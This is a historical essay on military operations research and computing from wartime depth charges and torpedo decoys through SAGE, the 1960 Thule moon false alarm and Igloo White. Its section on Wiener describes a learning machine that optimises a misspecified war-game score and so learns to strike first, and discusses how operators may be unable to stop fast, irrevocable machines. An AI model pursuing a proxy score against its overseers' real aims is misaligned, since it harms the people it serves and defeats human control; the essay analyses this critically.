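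In the other half of the attacks the submarine had already dived, and 50 feet may have been a better guess at its depth, but the crew could no longer see where to aim. Suppose crews drop their charges close enough in 40 per cent of attacks on visible submarines and 10 per cent of attacks on submerged ones, and a shallow charge can kill only visible submarines and a deep charge only submerged ones. In 100 attacks split equally between the two, the shallow setting would kill 20 submarines and the deep setting five. Even if three-quarters of the submarines had dived, the shallow setting would kill ten and the deep setting seven or eight. The average depth of all submarines was therefore a poor guide to the best setting, which depended on which submarines the crews could hit.

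The analysts predicted that a setting of 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success in an average attack. Coastal Command adopted it and told pilots not to attack a submarine that had been under water for more than half a minute. Morse and Kimball report that air attacks were more than twice as effective within a few months. They add that achieving as much with a bigger explosive charge or better aiming equipment would have taken years and millions of dollars.

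Accounts agree that the new setting was 50 feet but differ on the old one. The Naval Submarine League says the standard setting was 100 feet, while Morse and Kimball give 150. Squadrons did not all use the same setting, which may explain part of the difference.

The size of the gain is also less certain than the shallower setting's advantage. It comes from comparing results before and after the change, and Blackett's team was also working on aiming, the size of the charges and the spacing between them, which may have contributed. The half-minute rule could also have raised the success rate per attack. If half of all attacks had almost no chance of success, abandoning them would roughly double that rate without sinking any more submarines. That is an extreme case, because pilots could still attack during the first half-minute. But if Morse and Kimball's figure is a rate per attack, as their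 wording suggests, some of the doubling may have come from making fewer hopeless attacks.

The new setting made the fuze suit the way it was used, but only as long as aircraft kept surprising U-boats near the surface. A U-boat with enough warning to dive would again be out of reach.

### Homing torpedoes and noisemakers

By early 1943 Allied intelligence knew that Germany was producing a torpedo that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. Prisoners reported that its main targets would be escort ships, and *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a chapter in a US Navy history, explains why this made sense. Escorts were small, fast and agile, and often headed straight for the U-boat, so ordinary torpedoes tended to miss them. But their speed made them noisy, so a homing torpedo could detect them from further away.

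The torpedo's designers had to balance speed against the ability to detect a target, because a faster torpedo made more noise, which drowned out the sound of the ship. A ship that could exceed about 20 knots could usually outrun the torpedo, but many ships could not go that fast. A ship could also slow down to make less noise. At 7 knots, the torpedo could detect it from only about a fifth of the distance possible at 15 knots. But a slow ship was an easier target for the ordinary torpedoes that U-boats also carried.

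The Allies' main countermeasure was to tow something noisier than the ship. Minesweepers already used a pair of parallel steel bars that banged together as water flowed between them, and both navies adapted this device to work at higher speeds. The British version was called Foxer, the American one FXR and the Canadian one CAT. *FXR to Nixie* (2019), a history of torpedo decoys, describes these as three separate families of equipment, though many accounts treat FXR and CAT as copies of Foxer.

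Whether a ship needed one noisemaker or two depended on how sensitive the torpedo was to sound from different directions. The British device was 20 decibels louder than a ship, or ten times the sound pressure, and sound pressure is roughly inversely proportional to distance. If the torpedo was equally sensitive in all directions, it would therefore receive more sound from the ship only when the ship was less than a tenth as far away as the noisemaker. With the noisemaker 200 yards behind the ship, the torpedo would have to be within about 20 yards of the propellers. One noisemaker would then be enough, and this was the assumption behind the American FXR.

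The British suspected that the torpedo detected sound mainly from ahead, to reduce interference from its own propellers. If sounds from behind were weakened by 30 decibels, a figure Navy analysts thought realistic, then a torpedo that passed over the noisemaker and headed for the ship would pick up the ship as the louder source after another 50 yards or so. The British therefore towed two noisemakers side by side, about 100 yards apart, so that when the torpedo passed one, the other would be to its side. In the summer of 1943, information from prisoners seemed to support the American assumption, but it later proved false.

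U-boats first used the torpedo on 20–22 September 1943, against two Atlantic convoys. They sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged another escort. Acoustic torpedoes hit at least three of the four escorts. The Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts. The noisemakers were ready soon afterwards, within two weeks according to Gregory in *Surface Ships defences*. By the end of the year, Allied escorts had the gear to tow one or two of them.

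Morse and Kimball report that the acoustic torpedo sank a few destroyers before noisemakers arrived, but hit none that towed them according to doctrine, although U-boats fired many torpedoes at such ships and blew up several noisemakers. That claim excludes any ship whose crew used the gear wrongly or had to haul it in. Gregory gives a total of 77 hits from 464 acoustic torpedoes, about one in six, which he attributes to German records. His total does not separate ships towing noisemakers from other ships, so it cannot show how well the noisemakers worked. The Navy's analysts usually learned of a torpedo only if it hit something, and even then could not always tell which type it was.

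The noisemakers also made escorts worse at hunting submarines, so the torpedo hampered them even when it hit nothing. The towline limited a ship's manoeuvres, and the noise interfered with its sonar and let U-boats hear it from further away. Gregory adds that Foxer did not work properly above 15 knots, so escorts had to go slower when using it.

### When to answer a countermeasure

A force can also respond too early, as a similar contest over radar shows. In the summer of 1942 the Germans correctly concluded that Allied aircraft were finding U-boats by radar, and began fitting receivers that warned the crew to dive. Early in 1943 the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of about 10 centimetres, which these receivers could not detect. As losses rose, the German navy suspected first an infrared detector, then that aircraft were homing on radiation from its own receivers. The German air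 force had captured one of the new radar sets at Rotterdam in March 1943, but the news did not reach the navy until September. An effective receiver entered service only in April 1944.

Reports of the new receiver reached the Allies as early as December 1943, and several squadrons switched off their radar completely. Morse and Kimball estimate that this cut the aircraft's effectiveness to between a half and a third of its previous level, at a time when the receiver was not yet good enough to justify any such precaution. A later comparison of sightings by radar and by eye in the western Atlantic found that the receiver made little difference until the end of the war.

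Their remedy was to keep testing. A force that suspects the enemy of jamming its guided missiles, for example, should fire some missiles with an anti-jamming device and some without, and compare the results each week or month. If the odds are better than about nine to one that one option is better, the force should use it ten times as often as the other. If the evidence is weaker, it should use the option that seems better twice as often as the other.

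Suppose that 12 of 40 missiles hit without the device and 20 of 40 hit with it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11, so the odds that the device helps are well above nine to one. The force should fit it to ten missiles for every one left without it. Firing an occasional missile without the device shows whether the enemy has stopped jamming. Longer trials give more reliable results, but they give the enemy more time to change tactics, which makes the older data misleading.

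When both sides know the options and can switch quickly, Morse and Kimball use game theory instead. The following payoffs to the side firing the missiles are invented, but they lead to the same solution as Morse and Kimball's example. The payoff is highest when the enemy's jamming has no effect, because the enemy has also wasted effort on it.

| | Enemy does not jam | Enemy jams |
|---|---|---|
| No anti-jamming device | 2 | 0 |
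| Anti-jamming device | 1 | 3 |

Neither side has a single best choice. If the attacker always uses the device, the enemy stops jamming and the attacker gets 1. If he never uses it, the enemy always jams and he gets 0. If he uses it at random half the time, he averages 1.5 whether the enemy jams, (0 + 3)/2, or doesn't, (2 + 1)/2. The enemy can hold him to 1.5 by jamming a quarter of the time. Both must choose at random because an opponent could exploit a pattern.

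This calculation works for a contest between known options with known payoffs. The Germans could not have used it to discover that their enemy had a new wavelength, and most of the decisive moves in the radar contest likewise introduced something the other side did not know about. In *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, the history that includes the chapter on acoustic torpedoes, Sternhell and Thorndike (1946) warn in their preface that measures and countermeasures continually interact and that "no other conclusion retains its validity for very long". The same interplay later took place between drones and jammers in Ukraine.

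### Studying guns, sights and formations together

The Applied Mathematics Panel used similar methods on weapons that were still in development or had just reached the forces. The American government's wartime research organisation created the panel in late 1942 under Warren Weaver, a mathematician who had run the fire-control work that included Wiener's predictor. According to Rees's *Warren Weaver*, several hundred mathematicians worked on the panel's problems in groups at ten universities.

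Weaver admired the work of L. B. C. Cunningham, a ballistics instructor at the British Air Ministry. In 1937 Cunningham had proposed a model in which both sides fired at once, so that a designer could compare guns by their effect on who won. Ordinary gun trials measured accuracy and rate of fire against a target that did not shoot back. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* describes the model's first use by a group at Columbia University, which asked whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight 0.50-inch machine guns or four 20-millimetre cannon.

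Nobody knew exactly how much damage a bomber could take, so the group tried five assumptions. The machine guns were better under four of them, and the cannon were 20 per cent better under the fifth. Weaver called the study inconclusive, but it showed what information would settle the question. It also showed that the better gun depended partly on how tough the enemy's bombers were, which the enemy could change.

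The panel's largest study of bomber defence was of the B-29, an American bomber that went into production before the air force had decided on tactics for it. Researchers tested its central fire-control system and measured how quickly gunners noticed an attack and reacted to it. Others flew real aircraft in experiments in New Mexico. At the Mount Wilson observatory in California, a team fitted model bombers with lights in place of guns and measured the light with photocells, to find out how well bombers could defend themselves with different formations and gun arrangements. A group at Princeton was supposed to combine the results with studies of bombing.

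Weaver insisted that all this work be done together, because the results of one test might change what another should measure. The air force disagreed. It cared mainly about the flight experiments, eventually accepted the model tests, and had no interest in the Princeton work meant to connect everything.

Over Germany, a change in formation made for defence had already altered how bomber crews used their bombsights, and improved their bombing. In late 1942 Colonel Curtis LeMay, worried about German fighters, devised a tighter formation so that his bombers could better protect one another. A review in The Strategy Bridge of Charles McArthur's history of the Eighth Air Force's analysts explains that the new formation made the usual way of aiming bombs impossible, because each aircraft could no longer take its own sight for range. LeMay therefore had every crew drop its bombs when the leader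 did. Many officers doubted that this would work. When the analysts arrived that October, the Eighth Air Force had no system for measuring bombing accuracy, so they created one and found that bombing on the leader was more accurate.

### Weaver's idea of military worth

At the end of the war Weaver asked how an officer could compare weapons when so much depended on their use. He imagined a colonel choosing a new radar bombsight to develop. The colonel would need to consider its accuracy, weight, complexity and development time, but also the likely targets, the enemy's fighters, the supply of trained crews, the war plans and the cost of achieving the same result in another way. Weaver called this overall value "military worth". He described an imaginary "Tactical-Strategic Computer" that would take in all these factors and calculate how each choice affected the outcome of a mission, though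 he did not expect anyone to build it soon. He argued that the comparison had to be made somehow, "either by analysis, or magic, or blind guess", and he preferred analysis even when it was incomplete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an air force project after the war, named one of its first sections "military worth".

A study of British aircraft in the second half of 1942 shows how strongly worth depends on use. Morse and Kimball compare different ways of protecting merchant ships from U-boats, and estimate the number of ships saved by every 100 flights:

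| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys under threat | about 30 |
| Escorting all convoys all the time | about 3 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay for U-boats | 4 to 5 |
| Bombing U-boat bases | about 1 |

The first row is ten times the second because U-boats threatened convoys only about a tenth of the time. An aircraft designer would have struggled to match the gain a commander could get by knowing which convoy was in danger. The estimates also depended on temporary facts, such as how many ships a U-boat sank each month, and Morse and Kimball note that the values changed during the war.

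The analysts advised treating two quite different tactics as equal when their results differed by less than a factor of about three. They also acknowledged that they could learn little about untried tactics from data on successful operations, because crews who have found a tactic that works rarely depart far from it. They could not isolate everything that affected the results. Sternhell and Thorndike's history leaves out crew training and barely covers naval intelligence, so it may credit some tactics and equipment with gains that came from better crews or from reading German signals.

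To compare bombing a city with sinking ships, Morse and Kimball suggested counting the man-months the enemy would need to replace the lost munitions, factories or ships. They considered the destruction of housing perhaps less important, unless it made munitions workers less efficient. On this measure, killing residents would count only as lost labour. Morse and Kimball left it to the commander to add whatever the numbers omitted, giving politics, morale and tradition as examples.

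## Programmable computers and nuclear warning, 1947 to 1964

On 8 September 1948 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, asked for an estimate of what digital computers could do for the armed forces, and of the time, money and staff this would take. Project Whirlwind, an MIT group led by the engineer Jay Forrester, answered nine days later. The group was developing a fast digital computer with Navy money and had produced its first short reports on computers in combat in the autumn of 1947. Its answer to Compton, *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers* (Forrester, Boyd and colleagues, 1948), also known as Report L-3, uses the interception of supersonic missiles as its example of a tactical problem.

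A defence against such missiles would have to receive data from several radars automatically, compare them with earlier data, distinguish missiles from aircraft and predict where each missile would land. It would then have to estimate the possible damage, so that the defenders could concentrate on the most dangerous missiles. Finally, it would have to choose a launching site and fire "where time is too short for human intervention". The report also called for a system that engineers would not have to redesign whenever tactics changed or either side introduced a new weapon. No equipment then in use could do all this in the time available, but Forrester and colleagues thought that digital computers could.

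### A rule that engineers could replace

Bell Labs had built the assumption of straight flight into the circuits of the M-9 director. To change that assumption, engineers would have had to design new circuits and fit them to every director in service. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory, so programmers can change the prediction rule without changing the wiring. A new program could account for acceleration by predicting a position of *x* + *vt* + ½*at*² instead of the M-9's *x* + *vt*, using the same radar readings. It could also run both rules and use whichever had better predicted the last half-minute of flight.

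Programmable computers promised to make weapons less dependent on the tactics they were built for. Designers would still have to make assumptions about the enemy, but they could make them after the equipment had entered service and change them later.

Whirlwind's own history supported the promise. Forrester (1950), in *Discussion of the Comments on Project Whirlwind*, recalled that the group had first meant to simulate the behaviour of large aircraft, so that a test pilot in a mock cockpit could judge a design from wind-tunnel data. The original specifications fixed even the equations, but the group broadened them as it found other uses. The Army's ENIAC, built for ballistics, had also gone on to other work. Forrester thought any particular computer would probably not end up in the job its builders had intended. He had a reason to stress this, because an official panel had just reported that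 it could find no use for Whirlwind and wanted to end its funding unless somebody found one.

Report L-3 estimated that bringing digital systems into military service would cost $2 billion over 15 years. That sum covered research, training and field trials for every use Forrester and colleagues had in mind, including missile defence, air traffic control, codes and supply. Equipping the forces would cost at least as much again. The group based its estimate largely on the history of radar, judging that computers in 1948 were about as advanced as radar had been in 1937, and asked readers to treat the figure as a warning rather than a budget.

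A new program could change what the computer did with a radar's reports, but not what the radar could detect. Computers made up only a small part of the $2 billion estimate, and much of the rest would pay for connecting them to radars, guns and missile controllers and testing the result. The estimate left out the cost of redesigning the radars and fire-control equipment themselves.

### How SAGE intercepted a bomber

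In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Soon afterward, the US Air Force found a use for Whirlwind that the panel had missed, as the starting point for the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a computer network for defending North America against bombers.

In SAGE, radar stations sent their reports over telephone lines to a direction centre, which had two large computers, one working and one on standby. The computer matched new reports to the aircraft it was already following and updated their tracks. Operators watched the tracks on screens and could point a light-sensitive gun at one for more information. They compared the tracks with flight plans to find unidentified aircraft. If an officer decided to intercept one, the computer calculated a course for a fighter and sent it by radio, in some aircraft directly to the autopilot. The pilot used his own radar for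 the last few miles. SAGE therefore automated tracking and much of the steering, but left identification and the decision to attack largely to people.

To calculate the course, the computer had to find a point that the fighter and the bomber would reach at the same time. If the bomber is at position **p** relative to the fighter and flies with velocity **v**, and the fighter flies at speed *u*, they can meet after a time *t* for which

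|**p** + **v***t*| = *ut*.

Suppose a bomber 150 miles north of a fighter flies east at 500 miles an hour, and the fighter can fly at 600. The fighter should steer north-east to meet it after 27 minutes. Like the M-9's prediction, this calculation assumes the target holds its course and speed.

The assumption mattered much less than it had for a gun, because the computer could correct the fighter's course after take-off. Suppose the bomber turns south after ten minutes, when the fighter is 95 miles directly south of it. The computer sends the fighter north, and they meet about five minutes later. If the bomber turns north instead, the fighter gains on it by only 100 miles an hour and needs almost an hour to catch up, but the bomber is now flying away from its target. A shell fired at the original meeting point would have missed in both cases. SAGE could handle the pilot's manoeuvres better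 than an anti-aircraft gun because it measured the bomber's position repeatedly while the weapon could still turn, and reprogramming had little to do with it.

SAGE still relied on its radars detecting the bombers, on its telephone lines and centres surviving, and on fighters fast enough to reach the target. The historian Paul Edwards argued that an enemy could easily have jammed it, and that officials fudged the tests to hide its faults. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a dissertation on the organisation of American air defence, finds mistakes in Edwards's history but accepts his general criticism. Bombers never attacked, so SAGE has no combat record like that of the guns on the English coast.

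### Missiles overtake the network

In December 1955 the Air Force planned 46 direction centres at a cost of $1.16 billion. By 1957 it had cut the plan to 36 centres of two kinds, and it eventually built SAGE at only 22 sites. The programme was costing $2 billion a year by 1962, and Volmar cites an estimate of $11 billion for the whole programme. These sums probably do not all cover the same things, but in 1962 SAGE alone cost as much as Report L-3 had forecast for 15 years of military computer development.

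The Soviet Union had no bases close to the United States, and a large fleet of long-range bombers would have been expensive, so it invested in missiles instead. A bomber flying 5,000 miles at 500 miles an hour takes ten hours, while a ballistic missile covers the distance in about half an hour. SAGE had no weapon that could stop one. Its centres were also large buildings above ground, mostly at major air bases, so missiles could destroy them before any bombers arrived.

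In 1958, as the first centres opened, the Air Force began cancelling others to pay for improved centres that would be buried hundreds of feet underground and use transistor computers. It suspended that plan the following year, when digging had begun at only one site, in Ontario. By the time that site opened in 1963, with the old vacuum-tube computers, five other centres had closed.

How much a new program could have saved depended on what the attacker changed:

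| Change by the attacker | What a new program could do | What new equipment the defence needed |
|---|---|---|
| New routes, speeds or formations | Adjust the tracking and interception calculations | Little, as long as fighters could still reach the bombers |
| Flying very low | Join brief sightings by several radars into one track | More radars, because the earth's curve hides low aircraft |
| Jamming | Locate a jammer from the directions in which several radars detect it | Radars that are harder to jam |
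| Ballistic missiles | Predict where a tracked missile will land | New radars, faster interceptors and protected centres |

Programming helped most when the change stayed within what the radars could detect and the fighters could reach. To meet the threat to its centres, the Air Force planned back-up control posts at selected radar sites from 1962, at first worked by hand and later with their own transistor computers. Volmar counts 12 of these in 1972, along with six of the original SAGE centres, which stayed in service until 1983. The old computers thus remained usable against bombers for a quarter of a century, but the danger they addressed was smaller than the one that had justified them. Report L-3 had already used missiles as its example ten years before SAGE opened.

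Volmar doubts that SAGE began as a straightforward answer to Soviet bombers. He applies the "garbage-can model" from organisation theory, in which problems and solutions arise separately and sometimes meet by chance. Whirlwind fits this model fairly well, since it existed before anyone had settled what it was for. A programmable machine makes such a match easier because its builders can offer it for whichever problem has funding. This flexibility helps a project survive, but it is different from the flexibility that helps a weapon keep working when the enemy changes tactics.

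### The moon over Greenland

The United States built a warning system for ballistic missiles before it built a defence against them. The system's first large radar station, at Thule in Greenland, began operating around the start of October 1960. On 5 October the radar picked up the moon rising over Norway, and the station's computers sent a false warning of a large missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. By some accounts, the system put the certainty of an attack at 99.9 per cent.

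A radar measures distance by timing an echo, normally from the latest pulse it sent. This works as long as nothing beyond the radar's intended range returns a detectable echo. The moon is about 240,000 miles away, so its echo returns after just over two and a half seconds. A radar that transmits 27 pulses a second sends almost 70 more in that time. When the moon's echo arrives, the computer times it from the latest of these and reports an object a few thousand miles away at most.

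Roy Slemon, the Canadian air marshal in charge at NORAD, reportedly asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day very unlikely. The predicted missiles did not land, and the alarm ended without a response. Accounts differ on how seriously the staff took the alarm.

Slemon's question was a good one, because the meaning of an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose that the system gives one false alarm a year and never misses a real attack. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in 100,000, the chance that an alarm is real is

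0.00001 / (0.00001 + 1/365) ≈ 0.4 per cent.

In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in 100, the same alarm from the same radar has a 79 per cent chance of being real. These probabilities are invented, and nobody could have measured the true ones, but they show that a warning computer cannot calculate from radar echoes alone how likely an alarm is to be real. The calculation also requires a judgement about the enemy's strategy, which Slemon could make from the newspapers.

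Once engineers recognised that the radar was detecting the moon, the problem was simple to solve. If a radar slightly changes the interval between pulses, the calculated distance of a real missile stays the same while that of the moon jumps. The moon was also what Wiener called an "Augustinian" devil, an opponent that does not adapt to countermeasures. Reprogramming was well suited to this fault, but the fault was discovered while the system was on duty.

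### Wiener on war games

Five months before the alarm, Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered what would happen if a machine helped to decide when to start a nuclear war. His wartime predictor only had to predict where an aircraft would be, but he was now writing about machines that learned. His main example was a checkers (draughts) program by Arthur Samuel of IBM.

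Such a program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it stops playing and reviews past games to find the weights that best fit the games that were won. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. He expected people to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war, though he offered no evidence that anyone was building one. He thought automatic machines that did not learn were probably already in use.

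A checkers program can learn from thousands of complete games played under the same rules. The conditions of war change, however, so a commander has to judge how much of the past still applies. Wiener's example was Nelson, who took risks against continental navies because he knew from earlier battles how inexperienced they were. A machine could do something similar if it had a record of the enemy's conduct and a way to tell when that record was out of date. No such record existed for nuclear war. Wiener argued that humanity would probably be wiped out before a machine had enough experience to learn from, and that the techniques of such a war would have changed by then anyway.

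A learning machine would therefore have to train on war games, as present planning and combat systems train in simulation, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. Wiener warned that if those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might achieve "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including the country's survival.

Suppose, for example, that a game awards one point for each enemy target destroyed and deducts *c* points for each of one's own cities lost. Striking first destroys 90 targets and loses 40 cities, for a score of 90 − 40*c*. Waiting does neither and scores zero, so the machine will learn to strike first whenever *c* is below 2.25. If the designers set *c* at 1, more practice will only make the machine better at striking first. It cannot learn that *c* is too low, because it evaluates every strategy by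 the score.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener warned that a machine would pursue victory even at the price of exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had written survival into the definition of victory. He compared the machine to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a couple their wish for £200 as compensation for their son's death. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, leaves out Wiener's condition and summarises him as warning that machines following their programmed rules would probably do anything for a nominal victory, even at the cost of human survival.

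Wiener accepted that human commanders, like the machines, had no experience of nuclear war and learned from war games. In *God and Golem* he added that war games had always lagged behind real war, and that there were "no experts in atomic warfare". But a general who wins a game by losing every city at home can see that something is wrong with the game, whereas a machine can use only the score to evaluate the result. Wiener still did not think that human judgement made the rules safe. He suspected that generals, admirals and missile companies had an interest in playing down the damage, and might leave the worst consequences out of the games they wrote.

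His claim that nobody had relevant experience was also broader than it needed to be. Engineers could test missiles and radars, and doctors had studied the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But nobody could test how two governments would behave once both were using nuclear weapons, or what would be left of their countries afterwards, and a scoring rule would depend most on those two things.

### Too fast to stop

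Wiener argued that a person needs information as well as a switch to stop a machine that is pursuing the wrong goal. He compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are. If a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, they may not know that they should stop it until it has finished. Wiener concluded that anyone using a machine whose action was too "fast and irrevocable" to interrupt should be sure that its purpose was the one they really wanted.

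Forrester and colleagues had started from the same shortage of time, but in Report L-3 they treated it as a reason to let the computer fire without a person, while Wiener treated it as a reason to distrust the purpose someone had given the computer. Both can be right. A missile defence may have no time for a human decision, and if it fires at nothing, it wastes some interceptors, but a system that launches a nuclear attack on a false warning does harm that nobody can undo. Wiener's argument applies much more strongly to starting a nuclear war than to shooting down a missile.

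Wiener also considered "failsafe" devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump empties itself instead of bursting. He thought them useful against dangers that engineers understood but of little value against those they had not recognised. The false alarm at Thule is a fair example. A rule for rejecting echoes from the moon would have prevented it, but before that October nobody had made sure that the system had one. The system only gave a warning, and this protected the United States because people had some minutes to doubt it.

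### Samuel's reply

Samuel, whose program had been Wiener's main example, replied to him in the journal *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his argument. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has neither magic powers nor a will of its own. Apart from an occasional malfunction, he argued, nothing came out of it that had not been put in. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes a phrase missing from the first source's version of that sentence, "Wiener to the contrary". Samuel held that any intentions the machine seemed to have were the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derived from the programmer's by following his rules.

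This is a good answer to the part of Wiener's article about the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would dominate people. Wiener left himself open to it by mixing two kinds of story. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* who vows to kill the fisherman has a will of his own, and no computer of 1960 was like that. The monkey's paw has no will and does what someone asked for, which is how Arthur Samuel said machines behave.

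Samuel's argument therefore does not help him on the scoring rule. If the programmer puts in a rule that undervalues his own cities, a first strike is just the sort of subsidiary intention that the machine would derive from it. Whether the machine is original does not matter here, because a programmer may know every rule in a program and still not know what it will do. Samuel and Wiener could both fairly cite Samuel's checkers program, which only followed his instructions but beat him with moves he had not foreseen.

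Samuel's argument also does not answer Wiener's other points, that there was no experience of nuclear war to learn from, that the techniques of war keep changing, and that people would have little time to step in. The alarm at Thule came less than three weeks after Samuel's reply appeared. The computers there had no will and seem to have worked as their designers intended, but they still reported an attack that was not happening.

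Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on an earlier and calmer paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and his fears as largely unjustified, since the computer had contributed so much to human progress. This verdict hardly bears on Wiener's war-game argument, though it may be a reasonable response to his general gloom about automation. No government was known to have let a learning machine decide when to start a nuclear war, and the usefulness of computers in offices could not show what would happen if one did.

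Samuel also complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings, though on this point the two men disagreed less than they seemed to. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that if people let machines get the better of them, it would be suicide rather than assassination. He accepted some use of computers in military decisions. He wanted a machine to calculate what would happen if officials pushed the button in many different circumstances, and to identify when they should not push it rather than when they should. This would leave the decision with a person, but the machine's forecasts would still have to come from games about a war that nobody had fought.

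## Sensors, guided weapons and new doctrine, 1965 to 2000

SAGE never had to stop a bomber, but the next large American network of sensors and computers, Igloo White, was used in war from the end of 1967 until the end of 1972. It helped aircraft find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the roads and paths through the jungle of southern Laos that North Vietnam used to send troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam.

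Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had lost faith in bombing North Vietnam. In the summer of 1966 he asked the Jasons, a group of university scientists who advised the Pentagon, whether a barrier could stop the traffic south instead. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), they proposed one barrier across Vietnam to stop soldiers and another in Laos, made of mines and battery-powered sensors, to stop vehicles. Senior commanders opposed the plan. Work on the Vietnamese barrier stopped in 1968, after its sensors were sent to defend the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, and only the Laos barrier went into full service.

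### From a tremor to an air strike

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, of which at least three were expected to survive. Seismic sensors buried themselves in the ground and detected vibrations. Acoustic sensors, many of which hung in the trees by their parachutes, transmitted sounds. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a surveillance centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored the position of every sensor and maps of the known roads.

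*The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, explains how analysts used the signals to predict where a convoy would be. Three strings of sensors lay along a truck route. The analysts worked out a convoy's direction from the order in which the strings responded, and its speed from the delay between them. For example, if two strings two miles apart respond ten minutes apart, the convoy is moving at 12 miles an hour and will be four miles beyond the second string 20 minutes later. The analysts passed the predicted place and time to fighter-bomber crews, who found the place by radio navigation and covered it with small bombs.

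This was the same calculation that an anti-aircraft predictor made, applied to a road. A truck could not turn aside as an aircraft could, but its driver could stop, and a five-minute halt would leave the convoy a mile short of the bombs. Major General Alton Slay ran operations at the Seventh Air Force, the American headquarters in charge of the campaign. He doubted that anyone could prove these strikes had destroyed a single truck. AC-130 gunship crews claimed far more trucks than the crews of any other aircraft, but they mostly found their own targets with onboard cameras and infrared sensors.

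### How the North Vietnamese responded

The sensors could monitor a road only if the Americans already knew roughly where it was. This was Igloo White's main design assumption, but an estimated 19,450 engineers and labourers kept undermining it by building new roads. At the peak of the bombing they built a mile or two a day, much of it under trees or camouflage. When the Americans bombed a junction and sensors further along still detected trucks, analysts could infer that a bypass existed, but they had to find it in photographs of the jungle canopy.

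The North Vietnamese also destroyed some of the sensors, drove animals along the trail to set off others, and hung buckets of urine in the trees to mislead those that detected human sweat and urine. Nalty adds that they may have played recordings of trucks. Dinh Duc Thieu, a North Vietnamese general, said that his side could recognise an aircraft planting sensors because it dived at a shallower angle than a bomber and the sensors fell more slowly than bombs. People who knew roughly where the sensors had landed could then search for them.

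One effective response, which required no knowledge of electronics, was to run truck convoys between the American day and night flights. Daytime aircraft tended to return to base late in the afternoon, when their ground crews changed shifts, and the gunships waited for darkness to hide them from anti-aircraft guns. The Americans might have closed this gap by changing the maintenance timetable, but not by improving their sensors.

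Soldiers on foot were harder to find than trucks. A seismic sensor could detect walking men from at most 165 feet away, and in rain forest the range could fall to about 100 feet. One North Vietnamese soldier reported that guides pointed out each sensor by gesture and the whole battalion hurried past in silence. At Khe Sanh the same kind of equipment had tracked troops very well, because the hills limited the attackers to a few approaches to the base. In Laos the North Vietnamese troops had a network of paths, and the Americans did not know where most of them were.

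### Counting trucks

The Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. In April 1971 the staff of a Senate subcommittee noted that the total claimed for the past year far exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy believed were in all of North Vietnam. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent, which would leave about 5,000 for 1970–71. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls that discount arbitrary.

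Other American estimates make the highest claims hard to believe. At the end of the 1970–71 season, analysts at Nakhon Phanom thought about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. The claim for that season would mean aircraft had destroyed or damaged the whole fleet about six times over. North Vietnam could repair damaged trucks and get replacements from its allies, but Nalty puts its imports at fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970.

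The Air Force historian Eduard Mark partly defends the claims. He finds that the number of trucks the Air Force claimed to have destroyed roughly matches the number North Vietnam imported, so the claims are at least a reasonable starting point. This is plausible for 1968–69, when the Air Force claimed to have destroyed 4,356 trucks and only damaged the others it hit. It is less plausible for 1970–71, when the Air Force claimed to have destroyed nearly 10,000. North Vietnam was also preparing an invasion in 1971, which gave it another reason to order trucks.

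The Air Force did try to check its crews' claims. During the 1969–70 season, reconnaissance aircraft flew at dawn over places where crews had reported hitting trucks. In the first six weeks, their photographs confirmed 7 of 103 reported kills. Headquarters did not reduce its totals, because crews might have reported the wrong position or the North Vietnamese might have dragged the wrecks into the jungle. Both explanations were possible, since maps of the area contained errors of several thousand metres and bad weather sometimes delayed the flights by a day. But the photographs were a weak test if a missing wreck could not count against a claim.

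### A system that scored itself

Seventh Air Force analysts also converted the claims into tons of supplies. In 1968–69 they counted 2.09 tons lost for each truck destroyed and 0.52 for each one damaged, and gave values to fires and explosions as well. They subtracted the total from the cargo they believed had entered the trail. Estimates of how much got through differed enormously:

| Who made the estimate | Period | Share of supplies entering the trail that reached South Vietnam |
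|---|---|---|
| Seventh Air Force | 1968–69 | 18% |
| Seventh Air Force | 1970–71 | about 12% |
| William Momyer, a former commander of the Seventh Air Force, in retrospect | 1970–71 | about 25% |
| Thomas Thayer, a Pentagon analyst, in retrospect | Whole campaign | more than 67% |

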